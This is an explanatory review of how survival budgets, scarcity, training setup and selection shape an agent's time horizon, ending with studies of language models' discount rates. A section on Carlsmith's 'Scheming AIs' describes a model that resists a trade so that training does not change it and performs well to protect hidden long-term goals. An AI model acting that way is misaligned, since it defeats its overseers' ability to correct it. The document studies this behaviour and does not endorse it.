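Increasing the penalty for the disastrous outcome doesn't help, because an assistant with a budget of 10 would still lose only 10 if the −100 became −1,000,000. The designer would instead have to make a safer action more attractive, for example by adding more than 8 points to the neutral outcome that follows a request for detail. Jarne Ornia and colleagues prove that this works if some other action shares no possible outcome with the risky one. Rewarding satisfaction would fail here because the extreme answer usually produces satisfaction too.

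### Caution with many rounds left, gambling with few

Jarne Ornia and colleagues prove several results about when an agent with a budget will be careful and when it will gamble.

With a large enough budget, the agent picks the action with the highest expected reward. In the assistant example, more than 100 points per remaining round is enough, because no run of bad luck could exhaust the budget. The agent needs a smaller budget as fewer rounds remain.

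With a small budget and many rounds left, the agent prefers the action most likely to keep it going. According to one theorem, the agent chooses the action most likely to get it through the next round if that action's survival advantage, multiplied by the value of the rounds ahead, outweighs the immediate reward it gives up plus the possible difference in later value between having a small budget and a large one. The value of the rounds ahead usually grows with their number, while the other two quantities need not, so with enough rounds left even a slight survival advantage can determine the choice. A second theorem gives a similar condition for the chance of surviving to the end.

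With a small budget and few rounds left, the agent gambles. It chooses the action whose good outcomes contribute most to its expected reward, however bad the other outcomes are. In the last round it has no later rewards to lose, so it always gambles if its budget is small enough. The theorem's condition is sufficient but far from necessary. For the assistant's last round, it guarantees gambling only up to a budget of 0.5, but direct calculation shows that the assistant gambles up to a budget of 50.

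(One summary sentence in the paper links caution to large budgets. This contradicts its first result and its own discussion, both of which put the caution at low budgets.)

At low budgets, the assistant switches from the extreme answer to caution only in conversations longer than a threshold somewhere between 100 and 200 rounds. A rough calculation explains why the threshold is so high. From a budget of 10, the assistant must ask for detail 11 times before it can survive a moderate answer that goes wrong. Those rounds earn 11 points, whereas moderate answers would average 77 over the same rounds. Two successful extreme answers would raise the budget to 30, but with about a 10% risk of ending the conversation. Caution therefore gives up roughly 70 points to avoid a 10% risk of losing all later points, which is worthwhile only if at least about 700 points lie ahead, or 100 rounds at 7 points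 each.

A gambling example isolates the effect of limited liability. One coin always pays 1. The other pays 10 or costs 10 with equal probability, so it pays nothing on average. Yet an agent with a budget of 1 and three rounds to play should start with the risky coin. If it wins, it has 11 and can expect to finish with 13.75. If it loses, it finishes with nothing. Its expected final budget is therefore 6.88, compared with 6.50 if it starts with the safe coin. With ten rounds to play, starting with the safe coin is better, with an expected final budget of 11 compared with 10.

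The agent values rewards in every round equally, so none of this behavior comes from impatience. When it has a low budget and many rounds left, it accepts a reward of 1 now to protect much larger rewards later, which is far-sighted. Gambling in the last round isn't short-sighted either, because the agent has no later rewards to sacrifice.

Impatience would, however, change how the agent responds to a low budget. No action has an expected clipped reward above 9.5, so if the assistant had γ = 0.9, all later rounds together would be worth less than 86 points to it. A 5% chance of losing them would lower its expected return by at most 4.3 points, while the extreme answer gains 8 points over asking for detail. With a budget of 10, the assistant would therefore gamble on the extreme answer even in an endless conversation. A low budget gives an agent a reason to gamble when its horizon is short,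 whether because the run is nearly over or because the agent discounts steeply.

Jarne Ornia and colleagues calculated these policies for agents that know every probability and choose perfectly. The model has a single resource, a fixed list of outcomes and no learning. A trained agent might never discover that its losses are capped, or might learn general caution from early failures. The results show what is optimal under a survival constraint, but not whether training under one would produce an agent that behaves the same way elsewhere.

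### A minimum that must be met now

Suppose a robot at the trap-jackpot fork uses 3 units of charge per step and has 9 left. The jackpot is four steps away, so the robot would run out of charge before reaching it. If the near reward is a charger, the robot has to take it first, regardless of the value of γ. An observer who didn't know about the battery would see the robot choose a reward of 10 over a reward of 200.

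Tannira and Bettencourt show how a minimum can produce apparent impatience even before the agent is about to fall below it. They use a standard economic formula in which the benefit of consumption depends only on the part above a subsistence level. If an agent consumes c and needs at least c̄, its utility is

u(c) = (c − c̄)^(1−η) / (1−η)

where η is the risk aversion of a rich agent. Near the minimum, giving up one unit hurts far more than it does at a comfortable level. With η = 2, a small sacrifice costs 100 times as much utility when the agent is 1 unit above the minimum as when it is 10 units above.

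An agent's risk aversion is then ηc/(c − c̄), which rises without limit as c falls toward c̄. Volatility lowers a reward's effective growth in proportion to risk aversion, so a poor agent may do better to collect an uncertain reward at once when a rich agent would wait.

Saving also becomes harder. To justify letting its consumption grow at a rate g, an agent needs a return on its savings of

ρ + [ηc/(c − c̄)] · g

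where ρ is its own discount rate. The table applies both formulas to agents that all discount at 2% per step and have η = 2. The risky reward grows by 5% per step on average with a volatility of 0.2. (The formula for its effective growth strictly assumes constant risk aversion, so those figures are approximate near the minimum.)

| Consumption or resources | Risk aversion | Effective growth of the risky reward | Return needed for 1% growth in consumption | Discount rate an observer would infer |
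| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Far above the minimum | 2 | 1% | 4% | 2% |
| Twice the minimum | 4 | −3% | 6% | 4% |
| 1.25 times the minimum | 10 | −15% | 12% | 10% |

The last column shows the discount rate an observer would infer from the required return if they knew that η = 2 but overlooked the minimum. The poorest agent seems to discount five times as steeply as the richest, although both have the same discount rate. Tannira and Bettencourt offer this as an explanation of why poor people appear impatient, and it would also apply to a trained agent whose reward had the same shape.

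However, the extra return in the saving argument is proportional to g, so it disappears if consumption isn't going to grow. An agent that will be just as poor tomorrow needs a return of only 2%, however close it is to the minimum, because an extra unit will be as useful to it tomorrow as today. In *Why does poverty increase time discounting?*, De Courson, Frankenhuis and Nettle similarly object that earlier models predict discounting only if poverty is temporary and the agent expects things to improve.

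Their own model has two periods and a "desperation threshold", a level of resources that the agent tries to stay above. It predicts steeper discounting close to the threshold in all four situations they consider. An example with made-up numbers shows how this can happen even when the agent doesn't expect its resources to grow. The agent needs 10 units in each period and has 9 now. Its income in the second period is equally likely to be any whole number from 5 to 12, which averages slightly less than it has now. One extra unit now is certain to bring it up to 10, while one extra unit later does so only if its income is exactly 9, a one-in-eight chance. Even four extra units later would lift it from below 10 to at least 10 only half the time.

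If the same agent had 12 units now, the extra unit would not help it today but might be decisive later, so it should prefer to wait. The model of de Courson and colleagues similarly predicts that an agent that is safe today but not in the long run will be especially patient. Scarcity can therefore make an agent more or less patient, depending on when the shortage occurs.

A threshold can also explain gambling. The subsistence formula cannot, because it makes agents ever more risk-averse as they near the minimum and is undefined below that point. *Explaining the paradoxical effects of poverty on decision making* proposes that utility drops steeply at the threshold. An agent just above the threshold should avoid risks that might push it below, while an agent already below has less to lose and may need to gamble to get back up. The survival bandit produces a similar mixture of caution and gambling,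 but there the choice depends on the number of remaining rounds as well as the budget.

### Hungry animals and poor people

The idea that scarcity causes impatience came from observations of animals and people, which give mixed evidence. Van der Wal, Schade and colleagues (2013), in *Do natural landscapes reduce future discounting in humans?*, cite an experiment in which pigeons chose a smaller, immediate portion of food more often at 80% of their body weight than at 95%. The hungrier birds may have needed food immediately, so this needn't reflect a general preference for sooner rewards. Tannira and Bettencourt cite several studies that link poverty to steep discounting, but a poor person may take the smaller sum today because a bill is due and they can't borrow. *Negative Income Shocks Increase Discount Rates* reports an experiment that separated the effect of a fall in income from that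 of a low income. Participants discounted more steeply after their income fell, and slightly less steeply after it rose. When income stayed the same, participants with low incomes discounted no more steeply than those with high incomes, which counts against the claim that having little by itself makes people impatient. If trained agents resemble people here, a sudden loss of resources should make them more impatient than a steady shortage does, but none of the experiments on agents above varied the two separately.

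## Does the horizon set in training become the horizon of the trained agent?

In nearly all the experiments so far, someone chose the discount factor γ before training began, and danger, ignorance or scarcity during training could not change it. Harsh conditions might still make trained agents short-sighted by affecting which γ an engineer picks or an algorithm learns, by teaching the agent habits that resemble a low γ, or by determining which of many agents get copied. A low γ in training also does not guarantee a short-sighted agent, because some agents trained with γ = 0 have learned to give up reward now for reward later.

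### Choosing γ by results

When an engineer tries several values of γ and keeps the one that scores best, the choice depends on the environment. With little data, the best-scoring value will often be low, as in the simulations by Jiang and colleagues. This is probably the most common way for training conditions to affect an agent's horizon. If an engineer settles on γ = 0.9 because data are scarce, the agent keeps that value when data become plentiful, until someone tunes it again.

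Meta-gradient methods, which date from the late 2010s, can also tune γ automatically. They estimate how a small change in γ would affect performance and adjust it as the agent learns. Samiei and colleagues object that such an agent still has only one horizon at a time, so their agent used a small network to weight several horizons.

That network learned by reducing a prediction error, not directly from reward. The error was the difference between a state's value and the next reward plus the next state's value, with no discount. Values learned perfectly with discount factor γ satisfy Q(s) = r + γQ(s′), so they miss this target by (1−γ)Q(s′), which is zero when γ = 1. If the agent had learned every set of values perfectly, the network would always have preferred the undiscounted set. It preferred horizons of 2 to 32 steps when items were scattered, presumably because the agent had learned the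 longer-horizon values poorly. Samiei and colleagues' proof that the network finds the best horizon assumes that the horizon that earns the most reward also has the smallest error.

In half the runs of the four-room task, the weights favoured less suitable discount factors. The agent still collected the jackpot in every run, including some where an ordinary agent with the same discount factor failed, so the weights were a poor guide to how far ahead the agent would act.

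A flaw in an algorithm can also shorten the horizon, as it did in one version of AdaGamma, which drove the discount factor γ to the bottom of its range.

### Learning a short horizon with γ unchanged

Short training runs can lower the value an agent places on distant rewards even when the discount factor γ is unchanged. In *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017) studied agents whose runs stop after a fixed number of steps. In one test, an agent moved around a grid with goals worth 50 and 20 in opposite corners. Each move had a reward of -1, and a run ended after three steps. The agent learned by Q-learning with γ = 0.99 and was not told how many steps remained.

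Because it couldn't see how many steps were left, the agent experienced the time limit as a random event. One move in three was the last of its run, and the learning rule counted nothing after it. The value of a square not next to a goal therefore settled at

v(s) = −1 + ⅔ · 0.99 · v(s′)

where s′ is the best neighbouring square. A one-in-three chance of termination at each step would give the same formula. The time limit cut the agent's discount factor from 0.99 to 0.66, and its effective horizon from 100 steps to about three.

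On a square two steps from the 20 and six steps from the 50, heading for the 20 is worth 11.5 by this formula and heading for the 50 is worth 3.6, so the agent goes for the 20. Without a time limit, the same plans would be worth 17.8 and 41.7. If learning stopped and someone then removed the limit, the agent would still go for the 20, because its stored values would still reflect the old limit.

Pardo and colleagues correct this with a small change to the learning rule. When a run stops only because time is up, the agent still adds γ times its estimate of the next state's value, as if the run had continued. With this change the agent learned to go for the 50, even though its training runs still lasted only three steps.

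The way an algorithm searches for a policy can also make that policy short-sighted. *Completion vs Optimality* (Maass and Janzen, 2026) simulated a bricklayer's 49-year career with γ = 1. Hard work pays more at first but wears out the body, and the wear accelerates past a certain point. The agents learned with PPO, a common method that changes a policy in small steps towards whatever seems to raise reward.

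When the agents chose both their activities and their effort, their careers ended at an average age of 28. They had drifted away from bricklaying, their main task, and so broke a rule whose limit they couldn't observe. This looks short-sighted, but it may be largely because they didn't know the limit. Maass and Janzen then fixed the mix of activities, so the agents chose only how hard to work. All of them reached retirement at 65, but 8 out of 10 worked at full effort from the start and then declined. They finished at 0.52 on a measure of how well the body had held up. The best plan, which Maass and Janzen calculated backwards from retirement, finished at 0.79.

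Within about the first 1% of training, the agents settled on full effort at the start of a bricklayer's career. A new bricklayer has no damage yet, so extra effort brings an immediate reward with no visible harm, and the first policy updates increase it. Training on longer careers alone did not make these agents far-sighted, as those trained on careers of 13, 20, 30 or 49 years learned nearly the same habit. A version about a basketball player's career gave a similar result at three of the four career lengths used in training.

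There are some reasons for caution. One of the two exceptional agents finished at 0.825, better preserved than the supposedly best plan would have left it, so the measure can't match total reward exactly, as Maass and Janzen assume. The two careers also run on the same simulation software. And if wear doesn't accelerate, the greedy policy and the best plan leave the body in similar condition.

### Selection among agents

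In population-based training, many agents learn side by side, and at intervals a program replaces the worst with copies of the best. This can favour short-sighted agents. Suppose the agents face the trap-jackpot fork and the program ranks them by their reward every three steps. Agents that took the 10 would rank above those still walking towards the 200, and the program would replace some of the walking agents before they reached it.

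Selection can also have the opposite effect. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) found that it could lead agents with γ = 0 to give up immediate reward for later reward. The paper was motivated by systems such as news recommenders. A program that predicts what readers will click can improve its score by predicting better or by making its readers easier to predict. The second method raises the score only later, so a learner that counts only the present step should never discover it. Krueger and colleagues call such an incentive "hidden", and they built a small environment to test when it stays hidden.

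The environment is a prisoner's dilemma in which the agent plays against its own previous action.

| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always gains 0.5 now and loses 1 on the next step. Cooperation is therefore worthwhile when γ is above 0.5, and an agent with γ = 0 should always defect. It will then earn −0.5 per step, whereas constant cooperation would earn 0.

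Each agent consisted of a single number that set its chance of defecting. A learning rule called REINFORCE adjusted this number with γ = 0. With this rule alone, the agents almost never learned to cooperate, as intended. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training. Every T steps, the program ranked the agents by their reward on the last of those steps and replaced the lowest-scoring fifth with copies of the highest-scoring fifth. With large populations and short intervals, the agents often learned to cooperate, although γ was still 0.

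When T is greater than 1, an agent's score depends partly on what it did one step earlier, so agents that usually cooperate tend to score higher and the program copies them. But cooperation also appeared when T was 1. Krueger and colleagues explain this with an example of five agents that all cooperate and earn 0. One starts to defect and earns 0.5, so the program copies it over another agent. On the next step, the original defector falls to −0.5, while the new copy earns 0.5 by exploiting the cooperation of the agent it replaced. One step later, both defectors earn −0.5, so the cooperators, still at 0, have the highest scores and are the ones to copy.

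Krueger and colleagues ran two further experiments to separate the causes. In the first, they replaced the population with a second layer of REINFORCE that maximised total reward over T steps. Cooperation appeared only when T was greater than 1, which suggests that optimising over a longer period is enough by itself to produce cooperation. In the second, they used Q-learning with γ = 0 and no outer layer. The agent learned to cooperate most of the time in 10 of 30 runs.

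The Q-learning agent averages its rewards for each action, without knowing what it did on the previous step. When defection looks better, it defects repeatedly, earns −0.5 each time, and lowers its estimate for defection until cooperation looks better again. In the 10 runs, the estimates for both actions stayed close together at about −0.07. Cooperation persisted in longer runs of 50,000 steps. But it depended on an artificial start, in which the agent had a made-up memory of defecting twice in a row and began as if it had just cooperated. Without this start, the agent always learned to defect.

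Krueger and colleagues tried a remedy called context swapping, which moves the agents between copies of the environment. When an agent cooperates, the benefit then goes to whichever agent arrives next, so cooperating no longer improves the agent's own ranking. Context swapping brought cooperation close to the level seen without selection, although cooperation still reached 20% in populations of ten with T = 1.

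In a larger simulation of news recommendation, population-based training made the recommender more accurate, but it also changed readers' interests more and narrowed the mix of readers faster. Context swapping did not noticeably reduce these changes. Krueger and colleagues suggest that the copies of the environment had become so different that a good recommendation in one was no longer good in another. They also call the simulation extremely crude, and they built it so that recommendations would change the readers.

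An agent that consists of one number has no plans or goals, so these results are weak evidence about what a more capable agent would want. But they do show that setting γ to 0 in the learning rule is not enough to make an agent myopic if another part of the training process rewards attention to the future.

### Goals that outlast the episode

*Scheming AIs* (2023), a report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, distinguishes two kinds of episode. The "intuitive episode" is whatever unit the designers call an episode, such as a game of chess or a conversation with a user. The "incentivized episode" is the period over which training directly penalizes a model for ignoring the consequences of its actions. In the experiment by Krueger and colleagues, the intuitive episode was one step, but selection made the incentivized episode longer. Carlsmith adds that such selection may exert much weaker pressure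 than the main learning algorithm.

Language models predict one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, but training also rewards computation that helps with later tokens, because the model reuses its computation at one token when it predicts later ones. Treating each token as a separate episode would overlook this. *Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?* (2024) reports that a model can learn to prepare for later tokens when trained on artificial data. In ordinary text, computation that helps with later tokens seems mostly to be what the current token needs anyway, although computation done specifically for later tokens mattered more in larger models.

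Even if designers identify the incentivized episode correctly, the model may learn a goal that extends beyond it. Suppose training rewards a model for the gold coins it collects within ten minutes. The model might learn the goal of collecting coins within ten minutes, or of collecting coins at any time. If it never has to choose between coins now and coins later, both goals lead to the same reward. Carlsmith calls the second a beyond-episode goal.

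Carlsmith gives several reasons to expect such goals. A goal may be simpler to learn without a time limit. For example, a model given five minutes to solve a maths problem might just learn the goal of getting it solved, and making it indifferent to what happens after five minutes could take extra work. The model may also measure time in tokens or simulated steps, which don't correspond to any fixed length of time outside training. And a model that starts with a jumble of short-term habits might later reflect on them and settle on a long-term goal, though he notes that reflective people often still choose short-term goals.

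Designers may also want the model to plan beyond the episode. Carlsmith notes that a company seeking higher profits next year can't wait a year before giving each reward, so it might instead reward actions that look likely to raise profits. If the company judges those actions well enough, the model's best strategy may be to actually pursue next year's profits. Carlsmith also expects longer episodes to make beyond-episode goals somewhat more likely, because they give a model more practice at thinking about distant consequences.

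The main reason to doubt that a model will develop goals extending beyond the episode is that training doesn't directly encourage them, and penalises them whenever they reduce reward within the episode. A model given five minutes to solve a problem will get a low score if it spends them writing a letter urging people to solve it within the next century. Designers can also test for such goals by offering the model more coins later in exchange for fewer now, then train it to refuse.

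This test works best before the model understands that it is in training. A model that does understand might turn down the trade to avoid being changed, so that it could pursue its long-term goal afterwards. Training could even favour long-term goals, because a model that had them might perform well to protect them. Carlsmith doubts that a series of small improvements would usually produce such goals, though he doesn't rule it out. He compares it to trying to turn a man who wants to spend time with his family into someone devoted to the distant future by slightly adjusting his synapses.

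Measurements so far don't settle these arguments. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of otherwise identical models on invented documents. In one model's documents, the grader rewarded a certain coding style and another authority, such as the developer, wanted the opposite. In the other model's documents, these preferences were reversed. The difference in the models' behaviour measured how far they followed the grader. In checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3, this difference tended to grow as training continued. However, the method does not distinguish between a model that follows the grader to get reward in the current episode, which would be short-sighted, and one that does so to achieve a later goal.

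### Short-term goals with long-term behaviour

An agent could care only about the current episode and still act as if later ones mattered. In the button example from *Open Problems with Myopia*, pressing gives +1 now and −10 in the next episode. Suppose the agent in each episode knows that the previous one reasoned in the same way. If it presses, the previous agent probably pressed too, so it ends up with −9. If it refrains, the previous agent probably refrained, and it gets 0. The agent might therefore refrain without caring about the next episode.

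In another example from the post, an agent can press a button that takes 1 from it and gives 10 to the agent in the previous episode. It might press the button if it suspected that the earlier agent would let it exist only after predicting that it would press.

Both arguments depend on how the agent makes decisions. Under causal decision theory, an agent considers only what its action will cause. Pressing the button can't change the past, so the agent would press it and take the +1. *Open Problems with Myopia* suggests building agents that reason in this limited way, but warns that a causal agent might change how it makes decisions, because agents without this limit would do better in such situations.

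Ordinary training should favor pressing, since it earns one more point in the current episode whatever happened before. A commenter on the post adds that selection among whole policies could instead favor refraining, as it did for Krueger and colleagues.

We also can't infer what an agent's goals are from the fact that they are all short-term. An agent whose only goal is to avoid pressing a button will never press it, even though this goal isn't about the future. A model trained to imitate people one word at a time might imitate someone carrying out a long-term plan.

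### Does a learned horizon persist?

If harsh training does shorten an agent's horizon, the effect matters most if it persists once the agent is somewhere safe. Outside language models, the closest evidence comes from Pardo and colleagues, who trained a simulated one-legged robot to travel as far as possible. When it had a clock and each run lasted 300 steps, the robot learned to throw itself forward as time ran out, because the run would end before it fell. With the corrected learning rule, a robot trained in runs of only 200 steps could hop for at least a million steps.

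The shorter training runs thus led to the more durable behaviour. What the robot learned depended on whether the learning rule treated the time limit as the end of the task. The robot with a clock may not have been short-sighted in general, because it might have continued hopping if someone had reset its clock before time ran out.

Samiei and colleagues' agent kept learning as they moved it between tasks. They also helped it at each switch by resetting its learning rate and returning it to fully random exploration.

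Some language-model agents also keep habits from training. A web agent in *Thinking vs. Doing* (2025) trained on short interactions and often stopped early when it had much more time. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) reports the opposite problem in agents trained on longer examples, which sometimes kept correcting work that was already good enough.

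None of these studies trained agents under one level of danger or scarcity, stopped their learning, and then tested them under another. This experiment would be simple to run. Researchers could train four groups of agents with γ = 0.99, giving each group a different chance of termination per step (0%, 1%, 5% or 10%). They would then stop the learning, remove the risk, and offer each agent a choice between a reward of 10 now and a larger one ten steps later.

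If the agents adapted to the safe environment, they should all wait for any reward above 11.1. If they still acted as if the old risk were present, the second group would wait only for rewards above 12.2, the third above 18.5 and the fourth above 31.7. Every agent would need to have reached the later reward during training, so that the researchers didn't mistake ignorance or inability for impatience. The researchers could then turn learning back on and measure how quickly the differences disappeared. A version about scarcity would vary the agents' starting budgets instead.

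The results would probably depend on whether the agents had ever experienced safety. An agent trained only in danger has had no chance to learn that waiting is sometimes safe. One trained in both conditions, with a visible sign to tell them apart, should learn to wait when the sign indicates safety. The grid experiment suggests that an agent with fixed stored values and no such sign would keep acting as if the old risk were unchanged. An agent that plans from a model of its environment could start waiting as soon as someone corrected the model.

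## How do language models trade sooner against later when asked?

Researchers can offer language models the same choices that economists and psychologists offer people, between a smaller, sooner reward and a larger, later one. The psychologist Kris Kirby and colleagues published a widely used questionnaire of 27 such choices in 1999. *Does cross-modal discounting generalize to non-WEIRD cultures?* (2025) gives a typical one, between $80 today and $85 in 157 days.

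The researcher then estimates the discount rate k that best fits the answers, usually by assuming hyperbolic discounting, in which an amount A due in D days is worth A/(1+kD) today. In the example, the two options are worth the same when k is about 0.0004. Taking the $80 implies a higher k, and waiting implies a lower one. Questions with different break-even points narrow the range for k.

A high k may reflect doubt about the payment rather than impatience. When the choice involves money, k may also reflect the interest that an earlier payment could earn. An agent that can earn 5% a year elsewhere should demand at least 5% a year for waiting, however patient it is.

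### Rates close to market interest

Fish, Shephard and colleagues (2025), in *EconEvals*, asked 16 language models to choose for a user between $100 now and a larger sum after one month, six months, one year or five years. They asked each question 20 times, swapping the order of the options in half of the repetitions, and found the annual interest rate that best matched each model's answers. At a rate of 5%, a model would want about $105 in a year in place of $100 now. The rates ranged from 3.8% for GPT-5 mini to 11.4% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and most were between 4% and 8%.

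Most of these rates look like ordinary returns on savings or investments. The models may have been working out what made financial sense for the user. If so, the rates are weak evidence of how the models themselves value the future.

The models' answers were fairly consistent. Fish and colleagues gave each model a reliability score, which is 1 if the model switches from the $100 to the later sum at exactly one amount. A model that always picked whichever option came first would score about 0.5. All the models except Gemini 1.5 Pro scored at least 0.80, and GPT-5 scored 0.98. Giving the user any of 36 names barely changed the rates of the six models tested this way.

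An agent that discounts exponentially has the same annual discount rate at every delay. GPT-5 came close to this, but some other models had much higher rates for the first month.

| Model | 1 month | 6 months | 1 year | 5 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o4-mini | 3.1% | 4.1% | 3.7% | 4.7% |
| GPT-5 | 5.4% | 5.2% | 4.7% | 4.9% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 5.8% | 5.2% | 5.1% | 5.8% |
| GPT-4o | 12.7% | 6.4% | 5.7% | 6.0% |
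| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 24.8% | 12.4% | 12.0% | 9.0% |

A discount rate that falls as the delay grows is characteristic of hyperbolic discounting, but GPT-4o's rate falls too abruptly to fit a hyperbola. A hyperbola that gives 12.7% at one month would still give about 12% at six months. Fish and colleagues suggest that the models may be accounting for the inconvenience of having to wait at all, regardless of how long. A constant rate of 5.5% plus a fixed cost of 50 cents would produce rates of about 11.5%, 6.5%, 6.0% and 5.6%, close to those in GPT-4o's row.

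Gemini 3 Pro Preview chose $100 now over $105 in a month in only one of 20 trials. In that trial, it wrote that the payer might default, that the user might forget to claim the money, and that the extra $5 was too little to make up for keeping track of the payment. A perfectly patient agent could give the same reasons.

### The shape of the curve

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) offered models a choice between $1,000 now and $500 to $30,000 after one to 60 months. For each delay, they estimated the later amount that a model valued as much as $1,000 now. GPT-4o's answers fitted a hyperbolic curve closely and an exponential one poorly. Across models, the hyperbolic fit improved with general ability, although the researchers excluded models whose answers formed no consistent curve.

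The paper concludes that more capable models place considerable weight on the future, because their discounting is hyperbolic and a hyperbola falls slowly at long delays. But the weight also depends on the discount rate. A hyperbolic discounter with k = 0.1 per month gives a reward five years away a weight of 0.14, while an exponential discounter at 1% per month gives it 0.55. The paper's section on discounting reports no fitted rates, so it can't show how patient the models were.

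The result is also hard to reconcile with GPT-4o's answers in *EconEvals*, which imply a discount rate of about 6% a year. At that rate, a hyperbolic and an exponential curve that meet at five years differ by at most about one percentage point before then. If Mazeika and colleagues could clearly tell the two shapes apart, GPT-4o was probably discounting much more steeply in their questions.

### Are models more patient than people?

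Studies disagree about whether language models discount delayed rewards more or less steeply than people do. Ross, Kim and Lo (2024), in *LLM economicus?*, found that every model they tested discounted more steeply than people, with sums of up to $1,000 and delays from one month to 50 years. Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, gave Kirby's questionnaire to newer models and found that they discounted less steeply than people.

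| Group | Fitted k per day | Delay that halves a reward's value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People without addiction | 0.013 | 77 days |
| People addicted to heroin | 0.025 | 40 days |
| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | 0.0025 | 400 days |
| Qwen3, 8 billion parameters | 0.0016 | 625 days |
| Claude and Gemini | 0.0016 | 625 days |

(The figures for people come from Kirby's original study, and Qwen3 is a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba.)

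By this measure the models are five to eight times as patient as people without addiction. But someone with k = 0.0016 would take $80 today over $85 in 157 days, because the $85 would be worth only $68 to them. All 16 models in *EconEvals* would wait for the $85 if they applied their six-month interest rates. This gap may exist partly because the studies tested different models and partly because Fish and colleagues asked the models to choose for a user.

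Rios-Sialer and colleagues then used a second method that undermined their main result. They varied the later sum, up to 20 times the sooner one, to find where the model's answer changed, instead of scoring the 27 fixed questions. For the smaller Qwen3 model, the median k was 0.018, seven times the questionnaire's figure and higher than that of people without addiction. The larger model's answers changed on only 8 of the 27 questions, with a median k of 0.057.

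The models gave stranger answers when they wrote out their reasoning first. The smaller one chose $31 today over $620 in a week, and its stated reason was that immediate access to money "can be useful for immediate needs or opportunities". Its reasoning also favored $47 today over $924 in 160 days, and it chose the $47. When the later amount was $925, its reasoning still favored the $47, but it chose to wait.

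The questionnaire's k also fails to predict choices over longer periods. Another set of questions offered $20,000 in six months or at least $100,000 in ten years. With k = 0.0025, the $20,000 is worth about $13,700 today and $100,000 in ten years about $9,900, so the smaller Qwen3 model should take the $20,000. The two versions that the paper compares chose the later payment in 94% and 97% of cases.

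### The order of the options

Rios-Sialer and colleagues tested 30 models on 960 prompts each, including the choice between $20,000 and the larger sum. They varied the order of the options, their labels, the size of the later reward and the description of who was deciding. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the larger sum 94% of the time when the $20,000 came first, but only 17% of the time when the larger sum came first. It mostly picked whichever option came second, which its 55% average across the two orders doesn't show. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 preferred the larger sum in either order.

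Some prompts also set a deadline after which a reward would not count. With a two-year deadline, a reward that arrives in ten years is useless, so even the most patient agent should take the sooner $20,000. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a version of the smaller Qwen3 model that answers without written reasoning, chose the larger sum about half the time when the deadline was one to five years away. It mostly picked whichever option was listed first. Several leading models chose correctly in 95% to 100% of cases.

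The Claude models took the $20,000 at every deadline under ten years and switched at ten, exactly when the larger reward arrives. A model that reasoned correctly about delivery would switch there, but so would one following a crude rule about the number ten, which is how Rios-Sialer and colleagues interpret the result. Moving the delivery date would distinguish the two explanations. Better evidence of a shallow rule comes from deadlines of 20 and 50 years, where the smaller Claude models' answers again depended on the order of the options.

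*EconEvals* suggests that newer models answer more consistently, but *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) found little consistency in similar choices. It asked models to choose between a smaller sum today and $25, $55 or $85 later. A consistent model should choose the later payment more often as the extra amount grows and less often as the delay grows. Most of the models did not follow this pattern, including several that reason before answering.

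### Inside one model

Rios-Sialer and colleagues also looked for the parts of Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 that produce these choices. The model processes text through a stack of layers. Each has an attention component, which moves information between words, and a feed-forward component, which transforms the information at each word.

The researchers' most direct method was activation patching. They ran the model on one prompt, replaced the output of a single component with its output on another prompt, usually one with a different deadline or no deadline, and measured how much the answer changed. They also used an approximation of this method that needs less computation, and trained simple classifiers to tell short-term from long-term content using the model's internal activity. The methods all pointed to layers 17 to 35, roughly the upper half of the network. The attention component of layer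 24 had one of the largest effects.

The model's internal activity represented deadlines in order of length, from seconds to centuries, even though its answers often ignored the deadline. At the point where the user's message ends and the model's reply begins, this ordered pattern turned into a sharp division between the two answers.

To test whether they could control the choice, the researchers added a fixed pattern, called a steering vector, to the model's internal activity as it ran. At layer 22, this multiplied the odds of a long-term answer by about 3.4, equivalent to a rise in probability from roughly 54% to 80%. Reversing the vector favoured short-term answers. In open-ended replies, steering shifted the model's focus between immediate problems and strategic planning. Stronger steering made its writing worse.

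Steering shows that this activity can influence the answer, but not that the model has a single, stable degree of patience. The researchers measured a shift towards long-term answers rather than a change in k. The same layers also held information about whether a chain of reasoning was reliable, so the region isn't specific to time. The steering evidence comes from one small model, and the paper calls it suggestive.

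### What happens when the prompt describes a condition

If harsh conditions make language models impatient, a prompt that describes hardship might make them less willing to wait. Rios-Sialer and colleagues told the Qwen3 models to answer as someone addicted to heroin. On the standard questionnaire, the discount rate k rose by a factor of about 1.6 in both models, while it differed by a factor of nearly two between the two groups of people.

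When the larger model reasoned before answering, the same instruction made it wait on 22 of the 27 questions. It wrote that delaying gratification would help its recovery, and once chose to wait 117 days rather than take $54 immediately. The model seems to have drawn on writing about recovery from addiction rather than on how addicted people choose. The smaller model may have drawn on existing writing in a similar way when it cited inflation as a reason to refuse $85 in a week.

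Other prompt changes had mixed effects. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues, 2025) compared future-focused prompts with present-focused ones. Two reasoning models, DeepSeek-Reasoner and grok-3-mini, chose later rewards under the future-focused prompts, but they adapted only partly to the identity and location of the person they were deciding for. In *Sparks of Rationality*, steering models towards sadness did not consistently make their choices more orderly.

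Neither Fish and colleagues nor Rios-Sialer and colleagues told models that they were poor, that the later payment was uncertain or that a newer model would soon replace them. Even if such a prompt made a model take the sooner reward, this would not show that hardship during training has the same effect, because the model might be imitating a person in that position or responding sensibly to the risk described in the prompt.

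### Comparing models with different training

A more direct test of training's effect would compare a base model, which has only learned to predict text, with the assistant developers make from it through further training. For the closest comparison in these studies, Rios-Sialer and colleagues used two 4-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3: the original, which can answer with or without written reasoning, and a later version trained to answer directly.

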